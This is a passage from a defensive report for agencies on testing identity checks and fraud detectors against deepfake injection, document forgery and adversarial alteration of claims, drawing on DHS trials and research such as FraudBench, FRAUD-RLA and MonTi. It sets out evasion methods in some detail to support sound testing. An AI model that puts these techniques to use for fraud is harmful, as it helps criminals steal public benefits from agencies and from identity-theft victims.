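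The iProov red-team test mentioned earlier shows how the Shanghai method has developed. The team injected a live face swap, rather than a prepared video, into a financial company's identity check. Mitchell reports that the active liveness check raised no alarm and the team completed verification under a false identity. Because the phone was unmodified, a simple search for tampered phones would probably have missed the attack. The result also suggests that head movement in response to a prompt is weak evidence of a real camera.

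### What officials and vendors report about deepfakes

The inspectorate of the US Social Security Administration has seen criminals use deepfakes against the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Chad Bungard, described the problem at an event that *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts* (Graham, 2026) covered in September. ExecutiveGov reports that criminals use deepfakes to try to change the account into which benefits are paid, to impersonate other people, and to impersonate trusted organisations, sometimes with the names of real employees.

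Bungard's account is direct evidence that such attempts occur, but it includes no count of attempts or successes. Two of the three uses fall outside an identity check at application. A criminal who changes a payment account targets someone who has already passed that check, and one who poses as the agency to deceive a claimant may never interact with the agency's software. The $40.1 billion in deepfake-driven losses that Bungard cited for 2027 is a projection from consultancies' data, not a forecast for Social Security.

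Vendors gave larger numbers to a House subcommittee in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud fuels debate over continuous identity verification*. Jordan Burris of Socure, which sells identity verification, described a ring that used generative AI to create 24,148 synthetic identities. By Socure's count, the ring made 35,894 attacks on government and commercial targets in about 30 days. David Maimon of SentiLink, another fraud-prevention company, testified that criminals combine AI-generated faces, false licences and deepfake video to get past remote checks, including in tax refund fraud.

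Socure's figures count attempts rather than payments, and rest on its own judgement of which applications were fraudulent. Many of the attacks began less than 48 hours after the ring created the identity, so an agency could defend against them by checking how long an applicant's email address and phone number have existed. A patient ring would wait before applying, but the check would at least slow it down.

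### What the standards measure

The international standard for testing liveness checks is ISO/IEC 30107-3. It separates errors on fakes from errors on honest people:

- *APCER*, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of fakes of one type that the liveness check accepts as real.
- *BPCER*, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of honest attempts that it rejects as fake.
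- *IAPAR*, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share of fakes of one type that get through the whole system, including the face match.

Temoshok and colleagues require an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 7%. Face matching may accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right person at most once in 100. Document readers may accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents.

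Jaklitsch needed to beat only the document check, because he supplied both faces. If one forged licence in ten passes and one wrong face in 10,000 matches, multiplying the rates to get one in 100,000 would therefore understate the risk of this attack. At NIST's limit, 100 of 1,000 such attempts would get through, and at $5,000 a claim they would cost the programme in the running example $500,000.

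Injection attacks need a separate test. According to Mitchell, the European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers resistance to them. iProov (2025) calls it the world's only standard for detecting such attacks and claims to have passed. A buyer should still ask how the laboratory fed in false images and what those images showed, because a product may block a recorded video but miss a live face swap.

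NIST evaluates morph detectors separately from face matchers, by how many morphs they miss at a given rate of false alarms. Some detectors examine only the submitted photograph, while others compare it with a trusted live picture of the applicant. Those that examine only the photograph tend to do worse on morphs made by a method absent from their training data, so a buyer should ask for results on morphs made by unfamiliar methods. A face matcher's low false match rate is no substitute for these results, because a morph resembles both of the people it combines.

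### What the government trials found

The best public evidence on complete products comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tests remote identity systems at a site in Maryland. Its latest series of tests, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, set minimum thresholds and stricter goals for each stage.

| Stage | Systems | Met every threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
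| Face matching | 16 | 10 | Impostors who resembled the victim demographically |
| Document reading | 7 | 1 | Five systems accepted too many forgeries |
| Liveness | 18 | 2 | Eleven of 12 passive systems accepted too many fakes |

Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the face-matching trial used 1,632 volunteers. Demographically similar impostors raised the median system's false match rate elevenfold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A ring with a large stock of stolen identities can choose victims who resemble its members. If the false match rate is one in 10,000, a ring that tries 10,000 identities would expect one match, and an elevenfold increase would raise that to 11. A requirement that covers only randomly chosen impostors does not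 account for this increase.

Document checks did worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system wrongly rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forgeries. Only one system met every threshold. These results are for documents from two states, Maryland and California, so an agency elsewhere would need to test systems on the documents its own claimants hold.

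The liveness trial tested six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* identifies the two that met every threshold as a passive system from Paravision and an active one from Idemia Public Security. Paravision's system accepted 1.7% of fakes and rejected under 0.5% of honest users, while Idemia's accepted 3.3% and rejected 4.8%. Another active system accepted no fakes but rejected about 6% of honest users, narrowly missing the threshold for such errors. Paravision's (2026) claim to have outperformed the best active system in security therefore depends on which active system counts as best.

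Laboratory certificates can look much better than these results. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* explains that iBeta, a testing laboratory, requires products to stop every fake but often allows them to reject up to 15% of honest attempts. iBeta's public list shows only that a product passed, and many vendors don't publish how often their product rejects honest users. In the running example, a 15% rate would turn away 14,850 of the 99,000 honest claimants each month. An official who sees "0% attack success" on a certificate should first ask for the rate at which the product rejected honest attempts.

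### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a laboratory makes 300 independent attempts to fool a liveness check and none succeeds. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *r*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

With *r* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A system that lets through 1% of fakes would thus produce a clean result about once in 20 such tests. More generally, after *n* failures and no success, the highest true rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

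If 1% of attempts succeed, a fraud ring that makes 1,000 attempts would expect about ten successes, worth $50,000 in the running example. Whether the ring profits depends on the cost of each attempt. The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But an agency that needs assurance that the rate is no higher than 0.1% has to commission about 3,000 test attempts rather than rely on a certificate based on 300.

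The independence of the attempts matters as much as their number. If the laboratory makes ten masks and shows each one 30 times, it has 300 attempts but perhaps only ten independent trials, because a mask that fails once will probably fail again. If no mask gets through in ten independent trials, the true success rate could still be about 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers.) The agency should ask how many different fakes, target faces and phones the laboratory used.

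An average success rate can also hide one type of fake that works far more often than the others. In a test of five types, with 100 attempts each, four types might never succeed while the fifth succeeds 20 times. The average success rate would be 4%, which is under 7%, but a fraud ring that discovered the fifth type would use nothing else. If it made 1,000 attempts, 200 would succeed, rather than the 40 expected from the average.

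Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier DHS test series, one system failed to stop 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, which are about the cheapest fakes available. The median system missed 2%. Error rates also varied across phones, and an attacker can choose which phone to use.

Incode, a vendor whose passive system came second on attack detection in the latest trial, explains that DHS publishes only the error rate for the worst subtype of fake. It advises buyers to look beyond that number. The worst result is the right figure to focus on when the fake is cheap. An official could reasonably give less weight to a result for an expensive mask if the threat model includes no attacker who would pay for one, but should record the reasoning.

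The 3/*n* rule applies to each type separately. If a supplier spreads 300 attempts evenly over six types, each type gets 50, and if none succeed, the true success rate for each type could still be as high as 6%.

### Defences, and the honest people they turn away

The Shanghai and California frauds need different defences. Evidence about the camera and device would have helped in Shanghai. Temoshok and colleagues require providers of remote checks to look for signs of false camera software, simulated phones and phones with their protections removed. They recommend, but don't require, that the provider authenticate the camera or obtain technical proof of the device's condition. They also require providers to analyse all submitted images for signs of manipulation, and concede that liveness checks and live document capture can't address every such attack.

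Honest claimants with old phones, shared computers or unusual software may fail device checks. When that happens, it is better to give them another way to prove their identity than to refuse them.

Issuer records would have helped in California. The software could compare the selfie with the portrait that the licensing office holds, or read a document whose data the issuer has digitally signed. Either check makes it useless to print a new face on a copied licence and adds little work for the claimant. These checks don't stop a morph that the issuer itself accepted, or a fraud ring that injects video of the genuine licence holder. For a programme that already has basic liveness checks, access to issuer portraits is probably the better first investment where the law allows it, because several of the latest document readers performed so badly.

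Agencies can also search for a new applicant's face among earlier applicants. This could have exposed a man who appeared under many names. NIST permits such searches after a privacy assessment, but limits false matches to one search in 1,000. In the running example, that rate would still wrongly link up to 99 of the 99,000 honest claimants to someone else, such as a twin, each month. NIST therefore forbids agencies from refusing an applicant because of a match until a person has reviewed it.

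A cheaper defense is to send a notice to an address already on record. Temoshok and colleagues require one after every successful identity check, with instructions for anyone who never applied. Jaklitsch had the benefit cards sent to addresses he controlled, so a letter to the victim's known address might have exposed a claim early, but only if the address was current and the victim opened the letter.

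All these checks reject honest people, and the losses accumulate. Suppose a programme's systems run at the limits, rejecting 10% of honest claimants at document reading, 5% at the liveness check (the threshold in the latest DHS trial) and 1% at the face match. If the errors are independent, the share who pass everything is:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 84.6%

About 15,200 of the 99,000 honest claimants would fail each month. If each needed a ten-minute video call, the calls would take roughly 2,500 staff hours, or about 16 full-time employees. Better systems reduce the number of failures, but some groups still fail more often than others. In the earlier DHS series, active liveness checks failed 9% of volunteers aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. For face matching, NIST requires that no group's error rate exceed the overall rate by more than a quarter. An agency could write the same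 limit for liveness checks into its contract.

The fallback should therefore be part of the design from the start. Temoshok and colleagues recommend *trusted referees*, trained staff who can decide cases the automatic process can't handle, such as those involving people without the usual documents, people with disabilities and victims of identity theft. Someone who knows the applicant may also vouch for them, after passing their own identity check.

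Fraudsters can fail the automatic check on purpose to reach a more sympathetic human. NIST requires each route to offer comparable assurance overall, and the provider must record which evidence the applicant presented, what the referee decided and the reasons for any refusal. Attackers can also inject fake video into calls. NIST has staff ask for unpredictable actions during a call, such as moving an object between the face and the camera, but the iProov test is a reason not to rely on movement alone. An in-person appointment prevents camera injection, but some claimants can't travel, so a programme with high payments may need both video and in-person appointments, as well as some home visits.

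### Should the check ever end?

At the July hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Pete Sessions, urged agencies to consider monitoring identities continuously instead of checking them once. Burris proposed that agencies reassess risk throughout an account's life, using document and face checks alongside data about devices and behaviour. Maimon wanted real-time matching across tax, Social Security, unemployment, student aid, health care, motor vehicle and prison records.

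The argument for this is that a single check can't protect an account that a criminal takes over later, and the Social Security inspectorate's cases include attempted takeovers. Matching could also reveal one bank account behind claims in several programmes. Burris pointed to new screening of federal student aid applications, which Socure helped to build, and said over 92% of legitimate applicants pass automatically. The Department of Education expects the wider effort to save more than $1 billion in the current application cycle. The 92% figure comes from a vendor and the savings figure is a forecast. Even at that pass rate, up to 8% of legitimate applicants could face extra steps.

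Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned that digital identification could become a national identity card in practice and let governments or companies track where people use it. He wanted it to remain optional, with physical documents and in-person service still available, and he wanted technical barriers to stop issuers from seeing each use. He also rightly cautioned against treating all improper payments as identity fraud. GAO found that overpayments made up 82% of the $186 billion in improper payments reported for fiscal 2025, but fraud can cause overpayments too, so this share doesn't measure how much was innocent.

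The two sides are closer on some measures than on others. Maimon himself proposed narrow data, access controls, audit logs, retention limits and a way for applicants to correct errors. With those safeguards, an agency could compare bank account numbers across programmes without recording every time someone shows a digital ID. Collecting device and behavioural data throughout the life of an account is harder to reconcile with Stanley's objection, because the system works by analysing a record of the person's activity.

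Repeated checks also multiply mistakes. If a weekly recheck wrongly challenges 1% of honest claimants, and the errors are independent, 23% of them will face at least one false challenge during a 26-week claim. A check triggered by a risky event, such as a new bank account, would cover the payment-diversion attempts that the inspectorate described while sparing most claimants the extra checks. But it would miss a criminal who takes over an account without changing anything the agency watches. The case for continuous monitoring therefore depends on how common such thefts are, which none of the figures given at the hearing measures.

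## Testing whether fraudulent claims can be altered to pass

A fraudster who passes the identity check still needs a claim that scores below the detector's threshold. An agency can measure how easy this evasion is by taking fraudulent claims that its detector caught and searching for altered versions that it would miss.

### Why tests designed for images mislead

Most methods for such searches come from research on pictures. The tester starts with an image *x* that a model *f* correctly labels *y*, and looks for another image *x′* that satisfies two conditions:

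*f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* and ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε

The model must misclassify the altered image, and the distance between that image and the original must be at most ε, a number small enough that a person wouldn't notice the change. This works for images because an attacker can alter each pixel independently and the result is still an image.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and describes the limits that an attack on tabular data has to respect. Attackers can't change some fields. Other fields accept only certain values, so an age must be a whole number and a claimant must have exactly one employment status. Fields can also depend on each other, as when total debt has to equal the sum of a mortgage and card debts. A method borrowed from image research may fool the detector with a claimant who is 60% employed and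 40% unemployed, but the application form would not accept that record.

Distance is also a poor measure of how much an alteration matters. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters one field, but Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that it can mean a complete change in the applicant's real circumstances. A claimant can also overstate their earnings by $10,000 as easily as by $100. An image-style test can therefore exaggerate the danger by counting impossible records, and understate it by excluding large changes that any claimant could make.

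### A search for a feasible attack

A better test limits the attacker by validity and cost. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, define it as a search for an alteration δ to a record *x* that meets three conditions:

*M*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, (*x* + δ) ⊨ *T*, Cost(δ) ≤ *B*

Here *M* is the detector and *y* is the correct label, in this case fraud. *T* is the set of rules that every valid record must meet, ⊨ means "satisfies", and *B* is the attacker's budget. An alteration is a *feasible attack* if the detector mislabels the altered record and the record is still valid. For fraud, the tester should also require that the altered claim still be worth making, since a claim for $1 might pass easily but would gain the fraudster almost nothing.

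The result depends heavily on *T*. An agency can write down some rules from its own forms and regulations, and Ben-Tov and colleagues use software to infer others from past data. They check a set of rules for *completeness*, the share of genuine records that satisfy all the rules, and for *soundness*, which they measure by breaking a rule they know to be true and counting how often the set catches the resulting record. If the rules are too loose, the test will count impossible claims as successful attacks. Rules that are too strict will exclude attacks that would work in practice and make the detector look safer than it is.

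At least part of the protection that validity rules seemed to give models in earlier studies came from a weak search for attacks. Some researchers had concluded that the rules protect a model by themselves, because their attacks on tabular data rarely satisfied the rules and also fooled the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues applied the same kind of rules with a search better suited to tables, and raised the attacks' success rate from at most 60% to 87.6%.

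### How FraudBench changed the answer by changing the test

*TabularBench* (2024), a public benchmark, compares deep-learning models for tabular data under attacks that keep the data valid. It covers many model designs but isn't organised around fraud, where fraudulent cases are rare, agencies often use decision trees, and institutions hold many of the data fields. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) addresses those features and measures how much the result depends on the test itself.

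They use four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Share positive | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 284,807 | 0.17% | Card payments with anonymised fields |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | Online payments |
| LCLD | 1,340,968 | 20% | Loans, some of which defaulted |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Simulated card payments |

They also compare three families of model. The first is a small neural network. The second is XGBoost, which is often used for fraud detection in practice and builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The third is an ensemble that averages the scores of a neural network, XGBoost and a simpler statistical model.

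The benchmark keeps the model, records and size of change the same while varying the rules of the attack. There are three protocols, the last in two versions:

- *Unconstrained*: the attack can produce any record, however impossible.
- *Filtered*: the tester runs the unconstrained attack, then discards the invalid records.
- *Valid*: after each step of the attack, software repairs the record so that it obeys the dataset's main rule.
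- *Valid and changeable*: the software makes the same repairs, and the attack can alter only the fields that a real attacker could change.

For the loans, the main rule is the formula for the monthly instalment on an amount *A*, at monthly interest rate *r*, over *t* months:

Instalment = *A* × *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack raises the amount to $10,500 and leaves the instalment unchanged, the record is impossible. The repair step changes the instalment to $348.75, and the attack continues from the repaired record.

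The table below gives the results for the neural network without any defence. A *valid flip* is a valid record whose alteration changed the model's prediction. The counts contain fractions because they are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | PR-AUC, no attack | PR-AUC, unconstrained attack | Valid flips, filtered | Valid flips, valid | Valid flips, valid and changeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
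| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

CCFD serves as a control. Its fields are anonymised, so the researchers had no rules to enforce, and filtering made no difference.

On the loan data, filtering out the unconstrained attack's invalid records leaves 3.7 valid flips, while the attack that follows the rules from the start finds 2,832.3. The unconstrained attack changes the amount, rate and instalment separately, which nearly always breaks the formula linking them, so only about 0.1% of its altered records are valid. The low count therefore reflects the weakness of the attack rather than the model's resistance. Filtering also gives a PR-AUC of 0.306, almost the same as the 0.308 without an attack, so an official who saw only those two numbers would probably approve the model.

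The count of valid flips rose from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3 when the attacker could change only the fields the borrower controls, because every flip was then valid. In the "valid" version only 73% were, which implies about 2,830 flips in total. Freezing the other fields barely changed this total because the model relied so much on fields the borrower controls that the attack didn't need the rest. Every flip became valid probably because the attack could no longer break rules that the repair step ignored, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

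The online payments show the opposite pattern. Repairing the records so that, for example, a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard raises the count of valid flips from 0 to 93.7. Freezing the fields that fraudsters can't change then cuts the count to 4.3 and raises PR-AUC under attack from 0.079 to 0.412, close to its level without an attack. Most of this dataset's useful information is in fields that the attacker can't set.

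That conclusion is only as reliable as the list of frozen fields. Zeng and colleagues call their list for the online payments conservative, and many of the fields are hard for outsiders to interpret. If fraudsters can influence some of the frozen fields, the figure of 4.3 is too low.

### What the counts leave out

None of the four datasets contains benefit claims, and the loan data covers defaults rather than fraud. Zeng and colleagues drew a 10% sample of each dataset and used a fifth of each sample for testing. The CCFD test set therefore had about ten frauds, so the model's PR-AUC varied widely from run to run.

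The flip counts may also include good loans that the model newly labels as likely defaults, a result no fraudster would want. The PR-AUC of 0.105 probably has the same problem. With 20% of loans in default, a model that scored at random would get about 0.20, and 0.105 is close to the lowest possible value. The attack had almost reversed the ranking, perhaps by making good loans look bad as well as bad loans look good, whereas real fraudsters alter only their own applications.

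In other respects the benchmark restricts the attacker too much. The attacker could change each numerical field by at most a tenth of its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values vary. If stated earnings had a standard deviation of $20,000, the attacker could change them by only $2,000. The limit also seems too small to let the attacker switch a category, such as the purpose of a loan, which an applicant could do by ticking another box. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their limit doesn't measure the attacker's financial costs.

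For many agencies, the main gap is that the researchers report no result for XGBoost under either constrained version. They attacked it with methods that need no knowledge of the model's internals, either unconstrained or with filtering, and the results still depended on the test. On the online payments, XGBoost ranked last of the three model families under the unconstrained attack and first after filtering. On the CCFD card payments, it kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under one attack and fell to 0.002 under another. A supplier that ran only one of these two attacks could have reported either number, though the attacks may have changed the records by different amounts.

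### Which defences worked

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacked examples with their correct labels. Zeng and colleagues compare it with the ensemble and with *clipping*, which resets any value more than three standard deviations from the average to that limit. The figures below are for attacks restricted to valid records and changeable fields.

| PR-AUC under attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
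|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets. The gain was largest on the loan data, where the trained model did about as well under attack as the undefended model did when it was not attacked. Training on altered applications probably made the model rely less on what borrowers state about themselves. On CCFD, where the attack was unconstrained, adversarial training did not help.

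These results are encouraging but narrow. The researchers trained the model on the same kind of attack, at the same strength, that they then used to test it, so a different or stronger attack might still succeed. They also don't report PR-AUC for the adversarially trained models on unaltered records. An agency would have to measure that itself, because a model that resists attacks but flags many more honest people may not be worth using.

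Clipping failed because it only limits extreme values, and the attack used ordinary ones. On two datasets it made the results worse, perhaps because an extreme payment is a sign of fraud and clipping hides it. The ensemble also did badly, so an agency shouldn't assume that combining several models makes them harder to fool.

### How much an attacker needs to know

FraudBench's constrained attacks assume the attacker has full access to the model. Research on bank fraud has gradually replaced that assumption with more realistic ones.

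In 2020, Carminati, Santini and colleagues attacked six fraud detectors in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. They used real transactions from a banking group and added synthetic frauds. The attacker controlled only the amount and timing of each payment. In every version of the attack, the attacker could read at least a month of the victim's transactions, such as through malicious software on the victim's device. The attacker used that history and an old set of bank data to train a private copy of a detector, then sent only the payments the copy accepted.

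Between 54% and 100% of these payments got past the bank's detector, even though the attacker knew nothing about it. The strongest conventional detector, a random forest (which takes a vote among many decision trees), caught 96% of ordinary synthetic frauds in validation but missed 60 to 63% under attack. Knowing more about the system helped the attacker little. With the bank's own training data, the attacker got 57% of small payments past the random forest, compared with 63% with old data. Only full knowledge made a consistent difference. It let attackers evade every detector every time by sending only the safest payments.

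The study also shows why a tester needs a baseline. A system that a bank was using at the time missed 95% of the disguised small payments, but it had missed 88.5% of ordinary frauds in validation, so the disguise added little.

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) gave the attacker the training data but not the model, and barred changes to fields that the system sets itself. Their first attempts did poorly because standard software counted any score below 0.5 as a success. Fraud is rare, so real systems often set their thresholds far lower and would still have flagged many of the attacks counted as successes. With the correct threshold, the attack succeeded for every fraud in their experiment, but only 13.6% of the time against a deployed system. Tests on a private copy can therefore greatly overstate the danger. Still, in the running example,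 the detector catches 800 frauds each month, and if 13.6% of them got through, the agency would lose another $544,000 a month.

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, object that few criminals can obtain a bank's data or infect the devices of many customers. (Lunghi also led the 2023 work on attackers of payment-card systems discussed earlier.) They divide a payment into three sets of fields:

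*x* = ⟨*x*_c, *x*_k, *x*_u⟩

The attacker controls *x*_c, such as the amount, and knows *x*_k, such as fixed details of the card. The attacker doesn't know *x*_u, which includes the card's past transactions. After each payment, the attacker learns only whether the system accepted it.

This attacker can practice only by attempting real fraud and may lose a stolen card when a payment is refused, so the attacker must decide when to stop experimenting and repeat a pattern that works. FRAUD-RLA uses *reinforcement learning*, in which software improves by trial and error, to make that decision. Lunghi and colleagues report that it was effective on three datasets against two detection systems. They also argue that the altered payment needn't look normal to a person, since investigators see only the most suspicious transactions.

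| Work | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Carminati and colleagues, without knowledge of the detector | The victim's recent transactions and an old bank dataset | Amount and timing |
| Cartella and colleagues | The training data | Fields that a user can edit |
| Lunghi and colleagues | Fixed card details and whether each payment passes | Details of the payment |
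| Zeng and colleagues, constrained attacks | The whole model | Fields on a list of changeable ones |

A benefits fraud ring is most like the attacker in FRAUD-RLA. It knows the stolen details it bought but not necessarily what the tax office holds about the victim. It learns whether each claim was paid, but far more slowly than a card thief learns whether a purchase went through. A test simulating this attacker should count results from the first claim onwards and stop when a realistic supply of stolen identities runs out. The agency should also test against an attacker with full knowledge, in case an insider leaks the model.

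### When the detector looks at linked accounts

Many agencies also look for connections between claims. They can represent claims as a network, linking any two that share a detail such as an address, a doctor or a bank account. A *graph neural network* then scores each claim using its own details and those of its neighbours. This helps to expose a fraud ring, because one suspicious claim can raise the scores of the claims linked to it. But a ring can also file innocent-looking claims that link to its fraudulent ones, so that the fraudulent claims have neighbours that look normal.

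Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, tested this with an attack called MonTi. It adds a limited number of accounts or claims to a network after the detector is trained, and chooses their details and links jointly. The researchers used networks containing fake news and fake reviews, and a network of 122,792 medical insurance claims from an anonymous company, of which 1,264 were fraudulent. The table gives the share of the gangs' fraudulent items that three specialised fraud detectors missed before and after the attack. The attacker planned the attack on a general-purpose model, without access to the detector.

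| Detector | Fake news | Fake reviews | Medical insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48% → 88% | 30% → 56% | 16% → 19% |
| PC-GNN | 56% → 89% | 59% → 94% | 16% → 20% |
| GAGA | 22% → 41% | 28% → 30% | 16% → 27% |

The effect on medical insurance was much smaller. Choi and colleagues suggest this is partly because insurance claims have fields with a limited set of values, which leaves the attacker less room, and because the fake-news network has denser links and larger gangs. Still, when the attacker planned on the same type of model as the detector, GAGA missed 35% of the fraudulent claims, and one general-purpose network went from missing 17% to missing all of them. An agency that buys a network detector should therefore ask whether it was designed for fraud detection.

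Larger gangs benefited more from the attack. In the fake-news data, Choi and colleagues counted each gang's items together with their direct neighbours. The attack raised CARE-GNN's misses from 48% to 59% where the total was ten or fewer, and from 55% to 99% where it was over 1,000. Even with random links instead of carefully chosen ones, CARE-GNN missed 80% of the fake news overall, compared with 89% for the full attack.

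None of this would be visible in the agency's overall error rate. The detectors' error rates on insurance claims outside the targeted gang were the same before and after the attack, so a tester has to measure error rates on the gang's claims separately.

The attacker in these experiments could see the whole network and some of the labels, which an outside ring could not. The attack also chose details for the added claims without checking that each claim would be valid. In the insurance data, it added about 19 claims per gang on average, while gangs in the test set had an average of 5.5 fraudulent claims. Suppose each added claim costs $200 and each successful fraud pays $5,000, as in the running example. Against GAGA, the ring would spend about $3,700 to gain about 0.64 extra payments, worth $3,200, so it would lose money unless some of the added claims also got paid. Against the weakest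 general-purpose network, the same spending would bring in over $20,000.

An agency may therefore be wrong to assume that only it controls the number of linked claims. Applicants can't edit the count, but a ring can change it by filing more claims. Choi and colleagues propose looking at how a claim's neighbourhood divides into groups, and training detectors on simulated gangs, but test neither defence. A simple check would be to score each claim again without the links created in the past month. If a claim looks safe only because of those links, a reviewer should see it.

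### A test with a pass mark in money

To decide whether a detector is good enough to use, an official needs the losses at the agency's actual threshold as well as a PR-AUC. In the running example, the monthly loss at recall *R* is:

Loss = 1,000 × $5,000 × (1 − *R*)

In the earlier example, evasion that halves recall from 80% to 40% raises losses from $1 million to $3 million a month. If officials decide the programme can tolerate losses of $1.5 million a month under attack, the detector needs a recall of at least 70% on altered claims. It must also flag no more than 2% of honest claims, because otherwise the supplier could pass by lowering the threshold for flagging claims.

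The test itself could run as follows.

1. Take a random sample of confirmed frauds that the detector flagged but that nobody used to train it. Leave out honest claims, because only fraudsters will alter theirs.
2. Write the validity rules. Check that almost all genuine claims satisfy them, then break each rule on purpose to see whether the software notices.
3. Take the changeable fields from the threat model and estimate what it costs to alter each one.
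4. Set the attacker's budget. A fraudster who raises the chance of payment from 20% to 60% gains 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,000, so it is worth spending anything up to that amount on one claim.
5. Search for altered claims that pass. Begin with cheap changes that a fraud investigator would try by hand, then use at least two automated methods that keep records valid throughout. Repeat the search for each level of knowledge in the threat model.
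6. Ask staff to turn some of the successful records into real applications, with documents, on a test copy of the system. Reject those that couldn't exist or that another check would stop.
7. Calculate recall and losses under attack, and compare them with the pass mark.

Suppose the sample contains 400 frauds and the testers find a feasible attack for 100 of them. Recall falls from 80% to 80% × 0.75 = 60%, and the monthly loss doubles to $2 million. With a 95% margin of error, the loss is between about $1.8 million and $2.2 million, so the detector clearly fails. The detector meets the pass mark if no more than 12.5% of the caught frauds, or 50 of the 400, can escape. To allow for sampling error, the agency should look for about 37 or fewer.

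A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because the testers have found real ways past the detector, whereas a more skilful attacker might still beat a detector that passed. The calculation assumes that every fraudster uses the best disguise. If only a quarter did, and the detector caught 40% of their claims, losses would be $1.5 million rather than $3 million. An agency should plan for the $3 million loss, since fraud rings may share what works, whether the detector is a GAGA-style network or a simple scorecard.

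The same arithmetic applies to defences. Suppose adversarial training raises recall under attack from 40% to 60% but increases the share of honest claims flagged from 2% to 3%. The agency would save $1 million in each month it was under attack. Every month, with or without an attack, it would also review another 990 honest claims, which would cost $49,500 at $50 a review and delay 990 people.

### Evidence that applicants can't edit

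If a detector fails, the agency can retrain it, but the contrast between the loans and the online payments in FraudBench suggests that the agency should also change what information the detector relies on. Adversarial training has to anticipate the attacker's alterations, whereas a record held by another institution stays the same whatever the applicant writes on the form.

For example, a criminal who has stolen a pensioner's details can type in any bank account number, but can't make the bank list the pensioner as the owner of somebody else's account. The US Treasury runs an account verification service that lets a paying agency check whether an account is open and belongs to the person due the money. In 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that it would use the service to check requests to change the account a person's benefits are paid into.

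In the running example, suppose evasion has cut recall to 40%, and half of the 600 missed frauds use a stolen identity and an account in another person's name. If the check stops all 300, losses fall from $3 million to $1.5 million without any change to the detector. The check will also fail some honest people, perhaps because they have changed their name or share an account. If that happens to 0.5% of the 99,000 honest claimants, 495 people a month will need another way to prove the account is theirs.

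If a mismatch only adds to the detector's score, a fraudster may be able to offset it by making other fields look safer. The agency can prevent this by holding the payment and calling the claimant whenever there is a mismatch, regardless of the other fields. This stricter rule suits evidence that is rarely wrong, provided a person can release the payment quickly.

The check does not catch claimants who lie about their earnings and use their own account. The agency needs a different outside record to catch them, such as the employer's tax filings. The check also misses a criminal who opens a new account in the victim's name, since the names will match. The agency should include that attack in its next test, using the price criminals pay for such accounts as the cost of the attack.

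## Testing cameras, baggage scanners and network monitors

Attackers can interfere with cameras, baggage scanners and network monitors before a record exists, by changing what the sensor picks up. These systems build their records from a physical scene or live traffic, whereas a benefits claim reaches the detector as a finished record. The agency can also compare a claim's fields with records held elsewhere, but no bank or tax office can confirm what was in a bag.

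Threats are also far rarer than fraud, so airports have to test their scanners on staged bombs. A missed threat can lead to hundreds of deaths, compared with a $5,000 loss from a missed fraud in the running example.

### Attacks on stored data and attacks in the world

In many published attacks, the researcher alters the data after the sensor has recorded it, changing some numbers in a stored photograph or a table of traffic statistics before giving it to the model. Outsiders can rarely do this. Someone walking past a camera has to change their own appearance, in a way that still works after printing and at different distances, angles and light levels. An intruder has to send real *packets*, the small units into which networks divide data. The packets must follow the network's rules and still do the intended harm.

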